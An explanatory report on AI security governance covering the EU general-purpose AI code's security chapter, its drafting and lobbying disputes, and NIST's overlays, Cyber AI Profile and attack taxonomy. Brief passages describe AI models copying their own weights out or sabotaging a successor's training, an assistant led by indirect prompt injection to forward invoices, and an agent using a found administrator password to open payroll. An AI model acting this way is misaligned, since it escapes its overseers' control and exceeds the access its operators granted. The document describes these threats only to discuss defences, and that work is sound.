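The Trump administration's own proposal for sharing information about AI threats is an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Companies in one industry, such as finance or water, use ISACs to exchange warnings. The AI-ISAC would be the first to cover a technology instead of a sector. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told DHS to work with the Commerce Department's AI centre and the national cyber director's office to set it up.

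In February 2026 Andersen said that the plan was still "a pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials wanted to avoid copying what companies already had and to find the right balance between government and industry leadership. The centre does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. Like the Pentagon's framework, it has no announced date, so it does not count as stalled.

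Andersen also hoped to design the centre well enough that industry would not feel the need to build "a separate, parallel group". In July the White House announced another group, which brings AI developers together with essential services to share information on the vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems find, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group is called Gold Eagle and stems from the executive order of 2 June, S&P Global reports. Its stated aim is to get flaws in critical systems repaired before attackers can use them. Attacks on AI systems, like the one on Maple's assistant, are a different problem, and companies can still report those to the JCDC by email, using the checklist from January 2025.

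## 2024–2026: The EU code of practice and who shaped its security chapter

CISA can only ask companies to report attacks on AI, but the EU requires some to. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, puts legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Thirteen independent experts then wrote a voluntary code on how to meet those duties. The code's security measures deal mostly with the theft of model weights, which the British code covers in one sentence.

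### Why the act calls for a code

*The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the AI Act as a kind of product safety law that relies heavily on harmonised standards, the operational rules that European standards bodies write in support of a law. No such standard existed for general-purpose models when the act passed, and the duties for their makers were due to apply from 2 August 2025. The act therefore called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025. The experts who wrote the code described it as a possible bridge until a standard is ready.

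Every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must document the model and have a policy on copyright. The act presumes that a model has "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Makers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act does not define "adequate", so the code's Safety and Security chapter had to spell out what it means.

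The *Safety & Security Chapter* closes with a statement that assumes only about 5 to 15 companies would have these further duties. The statement also warns that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urges the Commission to update the threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, hosts a copy of the final text.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding. A company that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Signing mainly changes how a company proves that it complies. The European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code. A company that does not sign has to prove compliance in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers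 see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

As the first section explained, this is weaker than a presumption of conformity. Suppose thieves steal model weights from Larch AI, the fictional developer. If Larch had followed a harmonised standard on security, the Commission would have to show that Larch's protection was inadequate. Following the code would only count as evidence in Larch's favour. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) state among the chapter's objectives in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not conclusive evidence.

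The difference may be small in practice. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, so they would find it awkward to punish a company for following it.

### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

The Commission's AI Office opened the drafting process on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical measures against systemic risk, and governance inside companies. For their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests, the AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the text. The other participants commented on it in meetings and surveys.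 The group on technical measures handled security and was chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI.

The chairs had to work quickly. After an initial consultation that drew 427 submissions, they published a first draft on 14 November 2024 and took comments for two weeks, receiving 354 submissions. The second draft was open for comment over Christmas, from 19 December to 15 January, and drew 336. A third followed in March 2025, and the final text on 10 July, ten weeks late.

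Companies that make general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The act lets the AI Office invite these companies to take part in drawing up a code, while it gives civil society groups, academics and other businesses a supporting role.

The chairs left a better record of their reasons than NIST did with its Generative AI Profile. In the second and third drafts, they added a note after most commitments explaining what they had changed and why. In some notes, they distinguish the objections of model makers from those of other participants, without naming companies. The final version of the chapter has no such notes.

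### What a signatory does about security

The chapter applies to the makers of models, not to firms that build products on them, so the company behind the inbox assistant has nothing to sign. Its security commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing a model when a better one is free. A company must protect any other model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

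Larch would first set a Security Goal, the chapter's term for a statement of which attackers it intends to withstand. It has to consider outsiders who do not work for a government, insiders, and any other attackers it expects, given how capable its models are and will become. It might start with ransomware gangs and bribed employees, and would have reason to add foreign intelligence services once its model becomes good at hacking.

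It would then choose measures to meet the goal. The chapter lists them under five headings.

| Heading | Some of the listed measures | What Larch might do |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor login, filters for phishing emails, regular software updates | Apply the same login rules to office staff and researchers |
| Unreleased weights | A register of every device holding a copy, alerts when someone copies them elsewhere, 256-bit encryption | Register three copies, and investigate when an alert reports a fourth on a laptop |
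| Access to a model in use | Access only for approved people and software, with a check at least every six months | Cut the number of engineers with access from 14 to nine after the June check |
| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, isolation of the models themselves, checks for tampered training data | Let the new model run code only inside a sealed test environment |
| Testing and detection | Simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, integrity tests for staff, monitoring of all devices | Hire testers to try to smuggle out a decoy file the size of the weights |

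Limiting how much data can leave the servers is one of the simpler defences on the list. Suppose Larch's weights take up one terabyte. If Larch allows only one gigabyte an hour to leave, a thief who controls the connection needs 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to copy them all, which gives the security team time to notice. The chapter does not set a limit, so Larch would have to choose one that still lets its customers use the model.

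The section on insiders covers AI models as well as people. A model that can write and run code might copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage the training of its successor. The chapter's safeguards are a sealed environment, called a sandbox, and checks of the training data for signs of tampering. Those checks are also its main defence against data poisoning. They would help Larch but not a carmaker buying a small image model, because that model's maker is unlikely to be covered.

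Larch can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it has to explain the substitution in its Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office before release. The report also describes the Security Goal, the measures in place and how far they match international standards or other guidance. If someone steals the weights, Larch has to tell the AI Office within five days, while CISA's playbook sets no deadline. The five-day limit was already in the third draft.

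### How the text changed

The first draft dealt with safety and security in a single measure. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) both refer to security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's five levels run from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the most capable governments. SL3 is meant to stop well-resourced criminals and insiders, and SL4 most operations by governments.

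| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers to withstand | Well-resourced criminals and insiders (SL3) | At least SL3, and SL4 if the company foresees attacks at that level | The company decides |
| Listed security measures | Required | Examples | Expected, unless an alternative achieves the same objective |
| Assets | Weights and unpublished algorithmic insights | Also training data and code | Models and their physical infrastructure |
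| Insiders | Background checks and training | Adds AI models as a threat, and sandboxes | Adds integrity tests for staff and checks for tampered data |
| Outside security reviews | Frequent, by an accredited firm | Regular, as an example | Regular, if the company's own expertise is inadequate |
| Outside assessment of the model before release | For some risks | For every systemic risk, from November 2025, with exceptions | Model tests only, with similar exceptions and no grace period |

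Removing SL3 as the minimum security level weakened the chapter more than any other change. In December 2024 the chairs wrote that they expected feedback on the level. In March 2025 they kept it but turned the specific measures into examples, because participants had found them too prescriptive. In July they made the measures firmer but let each company choose which attackers to defend against. Larch could therefore aim to stop only ordinary criminals and carry out every measure to that standard. The AI Office can question the choice, but it no longer has a fixed level to compare it with. The chapter now mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a company may refer to when describing its security.

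The chairs had good reason to give way on timing. They had noted in the third draft that some security measures can take up to a year to put in place, and the final text came out 23 days before the duties applied. A fixed minimum would probably have put some signatories in breach on the first day. But the chairs could have kept SL3 and delayed it, as they did with outside assessors in the third draft.

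The second draft also had indicators that the AI Office could have measured. One set a target for 100% of access points to the weights to have the required controls. The chairs dropped all such indicators in March. The second draft also required the weights to be stored on dedicated devices, which hold only data at least as sensitive as the weights. The third draft gave this measure only as an example, and it is not on the final list.

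The code also came to rely less on American guidance. Under both drafts, companies were to follow technical standards such as NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, down to individual controls on simulated attacks. In the third draft, a company could also satisfy the measure on dividing up responsibility for risk by following part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The security appendix of the final chapter does not name any NIST document. A company may still use the catalogue, but doing so does not automatically count toward compliance.

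By contrast, the chairs expanded the duty to have outsiders assess the models themselves. Model makers told them that few qualified assessors existed, that the work could be onerous and unnecessary, and that a strict duty might amount to prior approval. Other participants wanted compulsory tests before every release. In December the chairs limited the duty to cases where a company could not show that its model added no new risk, or lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. In March they extended it to every systemic risk. Complaints about the shortage of assessors continued, and the chairs added the grace period in response.

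The final version's requirement for outside testers covers tests of the model but not the whole risk assessment. A company can skip outside testers if its model is no more dangerous than one it already has good reason to consider safe. Larch could use this exception for a cheaper edition of an existing model, but probably not for a much more capable one. A company can also proceed without outside testers if it searches early and finds nobody suitable, for example after a public call of 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

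In a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of experts agreed that independent audits before release would reduce risk, depending on the type of risk. 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. This does not fully answer the companies' objection, since there may still be too few qualified auditors.

### The charge of privileged access

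In April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, accused the Commission of favouring large technology companies, which they said "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The firms they named include Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in the EU.

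Criticism grew as the deadline approached. In June, campaigners prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote on 30 June that the Commission had given a small number of leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. The US government was also pressing for changes, and its mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

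The chairs did not answer the charge directly in their closing statement. They said the chapter came out of several rounds of feedback from companies, civil society and independent experts, and involved difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They called it the best framework of its kind in the world. The companies' arguments appear mostly in the chairs' notes on the drafts, and concern the burden of the measures rather than who had access to whom.

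The chairs listed the workshops in every draft, so there is little dispute that model makers had meetings that others did not. People disagree about whether those meetings distorted the text or gave the chairs knowledge they needed.

The case for technical expertise is strongest on the details. One listed measure is confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data encrypted even while a program uses it. The people who run very large models know best whether this works for a model spread over thousands of chips. A chair who had never run one could easily demand a measure that breaks the service or protects nothing. The final text calls for confidential computing "as appropriate", which is sensible if the technology is not ready everywhere.

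That case is weaker on the level of protection. The SL3 benchmark came from RAND, so the chairs did not need a model maker to design it. The companies knew what it would cost, but they would also have to pay for it and might call an expensive measure impossible, and the chairs had limited means of checking their estimates.

The drafts suggest that companies did not control the whole text. They had argued against compulsory outside assessment, but the chairs expanded it between December and March. The rules on insiders also became stricter. Some vendors wanted more security, too. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws, asked for simulated attacks and bug bounties. It writes in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that many of its recommendations are in the final text. It has a commercial interest in both measures,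 though they also make models safer.

The removal of the SL3 minimum is the critics' best evidence. It helped the companies, it happened in the last round, when Nemitz and Oueslati say the privileged access occurred, and the chairs did not publish an explanation. Pressure from Washington and the approaching deadline could also account for it. Publishing minutes of the provider workshops would have settled more of this than another round of surveys.

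### Who signed

The day after the code's publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Kroet (2025) reported that by 1 August 2025 the Commission had a first list of 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi.

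Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta has the same duties as the signatories but must show in its own way that it meets them. Because Meta did not sign, the AI Office cannot use the security chapter as a checklist for one of the largest model makers.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to find other ways to comply on transparency and copyright. This suggests that xAI found the security commitments easier to accept than the other chapters, which fits a chapter that lets each company set its own goal. The choice could equally reflect strong objections to the copyright rules.

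The list of signatories has since become shorter. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) now lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI. An earlier Commission list included the company Accexible, which the current one omits. The Commission gives no reason there, and the company could have withdrawn, merged or stopped making models. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai are not among the signatories.

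The number of signatures is a poor measure of the code's effect on security, because most of the 21 companies are too small to make models with systemic risk and follow only the chapters on transparency and copyright. The security commitments apply to only a handful, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied from 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In late 2026 the Commission can therefore act on models released since August 2025, which include most of the leading ones.

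The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to fix a problem and, as a last resort, take the model off the market. No fine for a breach of these duties appears to have been made public by early December 2026. That is unsurprising after four months, because the Commission has to hear the company before fining it. Requests for documents are a more likely first step, and they need not become public.

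In July 2025 the chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They praised the existing staff but said urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce but pays much better than government usually does and has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Without such people, the office would struggle to judge whether a Security Goal like Larch's is high enough.

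Signatories also have a say in how the Commission reads the code. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help apply it consistently. Companies that interpret vague phrases such as "as appropriate" differently can use the taskforce to agree on one reading. It also provides regular meetings with the regulator for signatories, which do not include the campaign groups that complained about the drafting.

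Companies send the AI Office their full safety and security frameworks, which describe how they manage systemic risk, but publish only summaries, and only when needed to reduce risk. There is some indirect evidence that the chapter is useful. METR, which tests AI models, used it to write a template framework that any company may copy, last updated in August 2025. METR (2025) had based an earlier version on the code's third draft, and later adapted the template to California's law as well. A company can thus use one document for both the EU and California, which is probably the code's best chance of spreading beyond Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly suggested that the chapter may indicate the norms that will shape global expectations.

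### The slower standards committee

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the harmonised standards that would give companies a presumption of conformity. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025. The committee had none ready by that date, so it had stalled by the test in the first section. The code of practice was also late, but only by weeks.

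JTC 21 was always likely to be slower. The code had 13 authors who could settle disputes among themselves, whereas the committee's experts, who come from national standards bodies, have to reach consensus before those bodies vote. Companies take part through their national bodies, so a multinational can have employees in several delegations. European consumer groups and trade unions may send representatives but cannot vote. Campaigners against corporate influence also complained about this process, reporting in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Unlike the code's chairs, these members do not have to be free of financial interests.

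Unlike the code, the committee's cybersecurity standard, known in draft as prEN 18282, supports the act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as the recruitment software that the fictional Juniper Staffing uses to rank applicants. Those rules require systems to resist attacks including data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead a model. Larch would follow the code for its model, and a company that built recruitment software on that model would follow the standard for its product.

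In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the most delayed drafts, aiming to have standards available by the end of 2026. A draft that passes its public enquiry can be published without the usual final vote, and small groups of experts finish the text. This saves months, but it removes a chance for national bodies to object and gives those experts more influence. The first AI Act draft to reach public enquiry, that same month, covered quality management, not security.

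Companies were already pressing to delay the act when the code came out, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The late standards strengthened their case, because a company can hardly prepare for rules whose technical details do not exist. Partly for that reason, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models, which had a finished code, stayed on schedule.

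## 2025–2026: NIST's open communities on AI security controls

In 2025 NIST tried a looser method for writing its guidance on securing AI than Europe's standards committee uses. Anyone could join the discussion, nobody voted, and NIST's staff and contractors wrote the text. The European committee is slow partly because its experts have to agree before national bodies vote. This NIST guidance work is separate from the agency's consortium, which has no task group for securing AI systems in general.

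The looser method has not been quick either. NIST is writing two documents this way and had finished neither by early December 2026. Meanwhile, a few named authors have kept revising a third document, a taxonomy of attacks on AI, with outside comments but no standing community.

| | Control overlays | Cyber AI Profile | Attack taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Adapt individual security controls to AI | Adapt NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI | Name and classify attacks on AI |
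| Writers | NIST staff | Two authors from NIST, seven from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government | Five authors from four organisations |
| How outsiders take part | Open Slack channel, workshops, email | Open community, workshops, online sessions, comments | Comments on drafts |
| First public text | Concept paper, August 2025 | Concept paper, February 2025 | Draft, October 2019 |
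| Latest text | Partial outline, January 2026 | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Draft of a new edition, November 2026 |
| Finished editions | None | None | January 2024 and March 2025 |

### How an overlay changes a control

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, applies to any kind of information system. A control overlay is a selection from the catalogue, adjusted for one kind of system. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, a webinar for anyone interested in the project, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) explained that NIST picks a use of AI, lists the threats to it, chooses controls against each threat, adjusts them, and compares the result with what an organisation already does. Pillitteri and Vassilev expected the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for other software.

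One example of an adjustment is to AC-6, the control on least privilege. Under the general version, reproduced in STIG Viewer's copy of the catalogue, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an organisation should allow users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks.

Suppose Juniper Staffing, the fictional recruiter, replaces its language model with one it trains on the results of past interviews. One program retrains the model every month, another scores new applications, and a third monitors the scores for sudden changes. All three use the same account, which can read and alter everything. An attacker submits an application with a malicious attachment and takes over the scoring program. Through the shared account, the attacker can rewrite the interview results that will be used to retrain the model next month.

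An inspector could object to the shared account under the general control, but Juniper might reply that its AI system needs all of that access. In its January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) added a paragraph advising organisations to consider giving training, scoring and monitoring programs separate identities and limiting each account to specific datasets, model files and computers. If Juniper did so, its scoring program could read applications and use the model but could not access the interview results. The entry also cites model poisoning and data poisoning by their numbers in NIST's taxonomy, so readers can look up the attacks the control is meant to prevent.

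The adjustment is in the "discussion" that accompanies each control, and Juniper only has to consider separate identities. The outline covers 11 controls, and NIST did not change the wording of the requirement in any of them. In one, on vulnerability scanning, it filled in how often to scan, which the catalogue leaves blank for each organisation to decide. It proposed scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals the organisation chooses.

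The selection of controls probably matters more than the new wording. Six of the 11, including measures to stop information about the model from leaking, are absent from the set NIST recommends for a system of moderate importance. NIST listed another 48 candidates, some as specific as automatic voltage controls for power equipment, and asked for comments on all of them.

The outline assumes that an organisation has already put the moderate set in place. This assumption suits a federal agency much better than a recruiter in Dallas, and NIST said it would revisit it.

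Nobody outside government has to use the overlays, which NIST describes as a starting point. But they could become legally binding more easily than most of the agency's AI guidance, because federal systems already need controls from SP 800-53 for their authorisation and auditors already have procedures for assessing those controls. An auditor could therefore add Juniper's separate accounts to an existing checklist, whereas auditors using NIST's Generative AI Profile had to write their own.

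Congress told the Pentagon to draw on NIST's 800 series for an AI security framework that affects defence contractors, but NIST plans to publish the overlays as a series of interagency reports, numbered IR 8605. The Pentagon could still use them, because the law also refers to existing cybersecurity documents generally.

### Five use cases and one outline

The idea for the overlays came from outside participants in an April 2025 workshop on the Cyber AI Profile, who wanted guidance on implementation, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. On 14 August NIST released the concept paper and opened a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anyone may join, question the NIST staff in charge and comment on drafts.

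The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It covers five uses of AI. In the table, the examples for agents and developers are illustrations, and the other examples follow NIST's own.

| Use case | Example | Planned report | Most detailed public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | Software that screens job applications or predicts when a machine will fail | IR 8605A | Annotated outline |
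| Generative AI | A chatbot that summarises a company's files for its staff | IR 8605B | Concept paper |
| AI developers | A company that has to protect the weights of its own model | IR 8605C | Concept paper |
| A single agent | An assistant that checks invoices and pays them | IR 8605D | Concept paper |
| Several agents together | One agent orders parts while another negotiates the price | IR 8605D | Concept paper |

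The table follows the planned order of release, which is awkward for companies worried about prompt injection. Maple Freight's inbox assistant would come under generative AI, or under agents if it can send messages, so its owner has to wait for a later report. The outline for predictive AI won't help much in the meantime. It suggests checking incoming data for hidden commands, much as security tools already look for malicious database commands. Database commands have a fixed grammar that a filter can recognise, but an instruction to a language model can look like any ordinary sentence.

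NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the overlay for developers would match controls with the advice in two other documents. Another problem with the overlay is that NIST has not finished one of them, the draft on misuse (AI 800-1).

NIST first hoped to release a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2025. In January 2026 it said it would publish drafts of the general and predictive AI volumes by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June, and finish the whole series in 2027. Neither draft appeared by June. In early December 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had the January outline and no public draft. The main news on the page was the project's new name, COSIS, adopted on 20 October after the executive order on "super intelligence".

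The project has missed two dates for a first draft. It does not count as stalled under the test in the first section, because its date for finished documents has not passed, but to meet that date NIST would now have to draft, consult on and complete five reports in about a year.

A vendor's influence is as hard to trace through a Slack channel as through live meetings. The outline records one change since the concept paper, a merger of four variants of predictive AI into two, without attributing it to anyone.

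### The Cyber AI Profile and its three focus areas

The second project adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use to organise their security work. The framework lists outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to AI in three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI to protect other systems, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI.

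*Secure* applies well beyond technology companies. The legal blog Inside Privacy mentions power grids that use AI to balance loads and customer service departments that use it to handle first contacts. The draft lists priorities and considerations for the three areas side by side in about 70 pages of tables.

One of the framework's outcomes, PR.AA-05, covers the same ground as the control on least privilege. An organisation should define, enforce and review who has access to what, and give nobody more than necessary. The fictional Maple Freight could work through it like this:

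| Focus area | Question for Maple | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | What may its own AI systems do? | The inbox assistant can read mail but has no permission to send it |
| Defend | What may an AI security tool do? | The tool can lock a suspicious account, but an employee must approve deleting one |
| Thwart | How might an attacker use AI to gain access? | Staff call back before granting access by phone, because a cloned voice may sound like the manager's |

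Whoever runs the email system can settle the first of the three answers, the security team the second, and the help desk the third. Putting the areas side by side helps a manager who has to assign all of this work, but someone who only wants to secure one assistant has to read past two columns. Megas and colleagues asked reviewers whether separate versions would be more useful.

The outcome is also much less specific than the overlay. It would call for Juniper to limit access, while the overlay would specify which programs should have their own accounts. NIST intends organisations to use the profile to set priorities and the overlays to put them into practice.

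### From 6,500 members to 1,400 comments

NIST says that more than 6,500 people have joined the profile's community of interest. Some press reports described them all as contributors, but people join by filling in a form, and NIST recommends joining as a way to hear about future events, so many members may have only read the emails.

Attendance limits support this reading. NIST (2026) capped each of its three online sessions in the spring at 500 people, so at most 1,500 people, less than a quarter of the community, could have attended. Nine people wrote the preliminary draft, and none of them worked for a vendor.

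NIST released the draft on 16 December 2025, discussed it at a workshop on 14 January and took comments until 30 January. It received more than 1,400 comments. The draft came with a template for commenting on specific passages, so one organisation could easily have submitted dozens.

At the January workshop, participants asked for more material on AI agents, examples of use, a consistent vocabulary, and filterable or machine-readable formats. They also suggested software bills of materials for AI. They wanted resources detailed enough to implement, especially for small organisations, but asked NIST not to make the profile too specific, because changes in technology would soon make it outdated.

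That second request resembles what trade associations had wanted from the Generative AI Profile, though NIST does not identify who made it. Durability is a fair reason for it, since a profile that named particular products or techniques would go out of date. Vague guidance is also cheaper to follow. The team developing the overlays had heard the opposite complaint, that guidelines were "often very high-level" and that auditors could not assess them consistently. A general profile with separate, detailed overlays is a sensible answer to both, provided the overlays are eventually published.

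NIST acted on several of the requests when it planned the spring sessions:

- on 28 April, participants discussed clearer wording for the priorities and considerations;
- on 5 May, they discussed agents and "zero trust", the principle that a system should check every request even if it comes from inside the company's network;
- on 12 May, they discussed other formats for the profile.

So far these are changes to the agenda. Nobody can check whether they changed the text, because NIST has not released the next version, the "initial public draft". NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" about ten months after the comment period closed.

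The workshop reports took a long time too. On 3 August 2026 NIST published both Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (2026), about 16 months after the April 2025 event it covers, and a report on the January workshop. NIST had posted short summaries sooner, so participants knew roughly what it had heard, but the full account came out only after the sessions based on it were over. The agency has since become faster. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which presents the findings of a May event with more than 400 participants, came out in under six months.

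*NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, from the law firm Crowell, warns that the unfinished profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs judging whether a company took enough care. That is plausible, because many companies already describe their security in the framework's terms. But a plaintiff would struggle to hold a company to a preliminary draft whose wording NIST is still reconsidering.

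### A taxonomy with names on the cover

The attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classifies attacks by the type of AI, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Each attack has a number, so a tester in one company and a developer in another can be sure they mean the same attack. Indirect prompt injection, which made Maple's assistant forward invoices, is NISTAML.015 and appears under three goals: making a system unavailable, corrupting its output and extracting private information.

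The March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is based on a literature review, conversations with experts and the authors' own research. The authors thanked commenters on the draft for essential suggestions but decided what to include themselves. The title page lists their employers, and that list changed in the draft that Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Davies and Hamin (2026) released on 9 November 2026.

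| Author | March 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apostol Vassilev | NIST | NIST |
| Alina Oprea | Northeastern University | Northeastern University |
| Alie Fordyce | Cisco | ElevenLabs |
| Hyrum Anderson | Cisco | Not an author |
| Xander Davies | UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute |
| Maia Hamin | US AI Safety Institute, at NIST | NIST |

Two of the six authors in 2025, Anderson and Fordyce, worked for Cisco, which sells security products. On Cisco's blog, they presented the work as part of the company's effort to help create and improve shared standards. A vendor could benefit from a taxonomy that emphasised the attacks its products catch. However, the 2025 edition also describes the limitations of widely used defences, which a company selling defences has little commercial reason to publicise. Fordyce now works for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, so the new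 draft still has one author from industry.

The title page discloses these interests, so readers can take them into account. The Slack channel and the workshops involve more people, but it is harder to tell whose view prevailed there.

The taxonomy has also kept up better with agents. The 2025 edition covered agent security in less than a page. The new draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them, according to NIST (2026). Comments are open until 18 December 2026, so the new edition can't be final before then. The 2025 edition remains usable in the meantime.

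A small team can still work slowly. The original draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), had only five authors, one from NIST and four from MITRE. NIST never finished it and replaced it with a new draft in March 2023. Mitchell (2023) reported in *NIST opens lengthy comment period on developing AI security-related taxonomy and terminology* that comments on the replacement would stay open for more than six months, until the end of September. The first finished edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), appeared in January 2024, more than four years after the original draft, and the project moved quickly only once it had a finished edition to revise.

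The taxonomy is meant to have less legal effect than the other two. Vassilev and colleagues state that it creates no legal requirement and provides no defence under any law. Its influence will most likely be indirect, through documents that borrow its vocabulary, as the overlays do.

### Standards for agents

Agents have a programme of their own as well. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's AI centre, then called CAISI, asked for information on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents, as ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) explains. On 17 February it announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three strands:

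- NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines, which industry can use when it writes standards for agents.
- NIST works to remove barriers to common protocols, the rules by which agents communicate with other software. The National Science Foundation, which funds research, pays for work on the security of open protocols.
- NIST researches how agents should prove their identity and how to test their security.

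The research on identity is relevant to the agent in the first section that found an administrator's password and opened the payroll system. The password was valid, and the payroll system could not detect that an agent was using it. If the agent had to present its own identity, the system could check that agent's permissions and refuse access. This is close to the overlay's advice on separate identities, but it would have to work across different companies' products, which requires a shared standard.

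NIST asked for answers to the January request by 9 March, expressions of interest in listening sessions by 20 March, and comments on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. NIST gave no date for a standard. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told financial institutions that engaging early could help them shape practical standards before those standards influenced purchasing requirements and supervisors' decisions.

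The initiative leaves the writing of standards to industry, so vendors have a larger formal role in it than in the overlays or the profile. Vendors also have to make their agents work together, which no NIST guideline could achieve alone. The risk is that they will choose protocols for convenience and address security only later.

### Why the drafts are late

Staffing probably explains part of the delay. NIST made the 2027 date for the overlays conditional on "available resources", and the same few people work on several projects. Vassilev, the taxonomy's first author, also presented the overlays in September 2025. At the January workshop, a panel covered eight other NIST projects on AI and security, including a test bed for privacy technology and a chatbot, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026). A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 also took up nearly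 half of the quarter in which NIST had hoped to release the first overlay, but it cannot explain the second missed date, in June.

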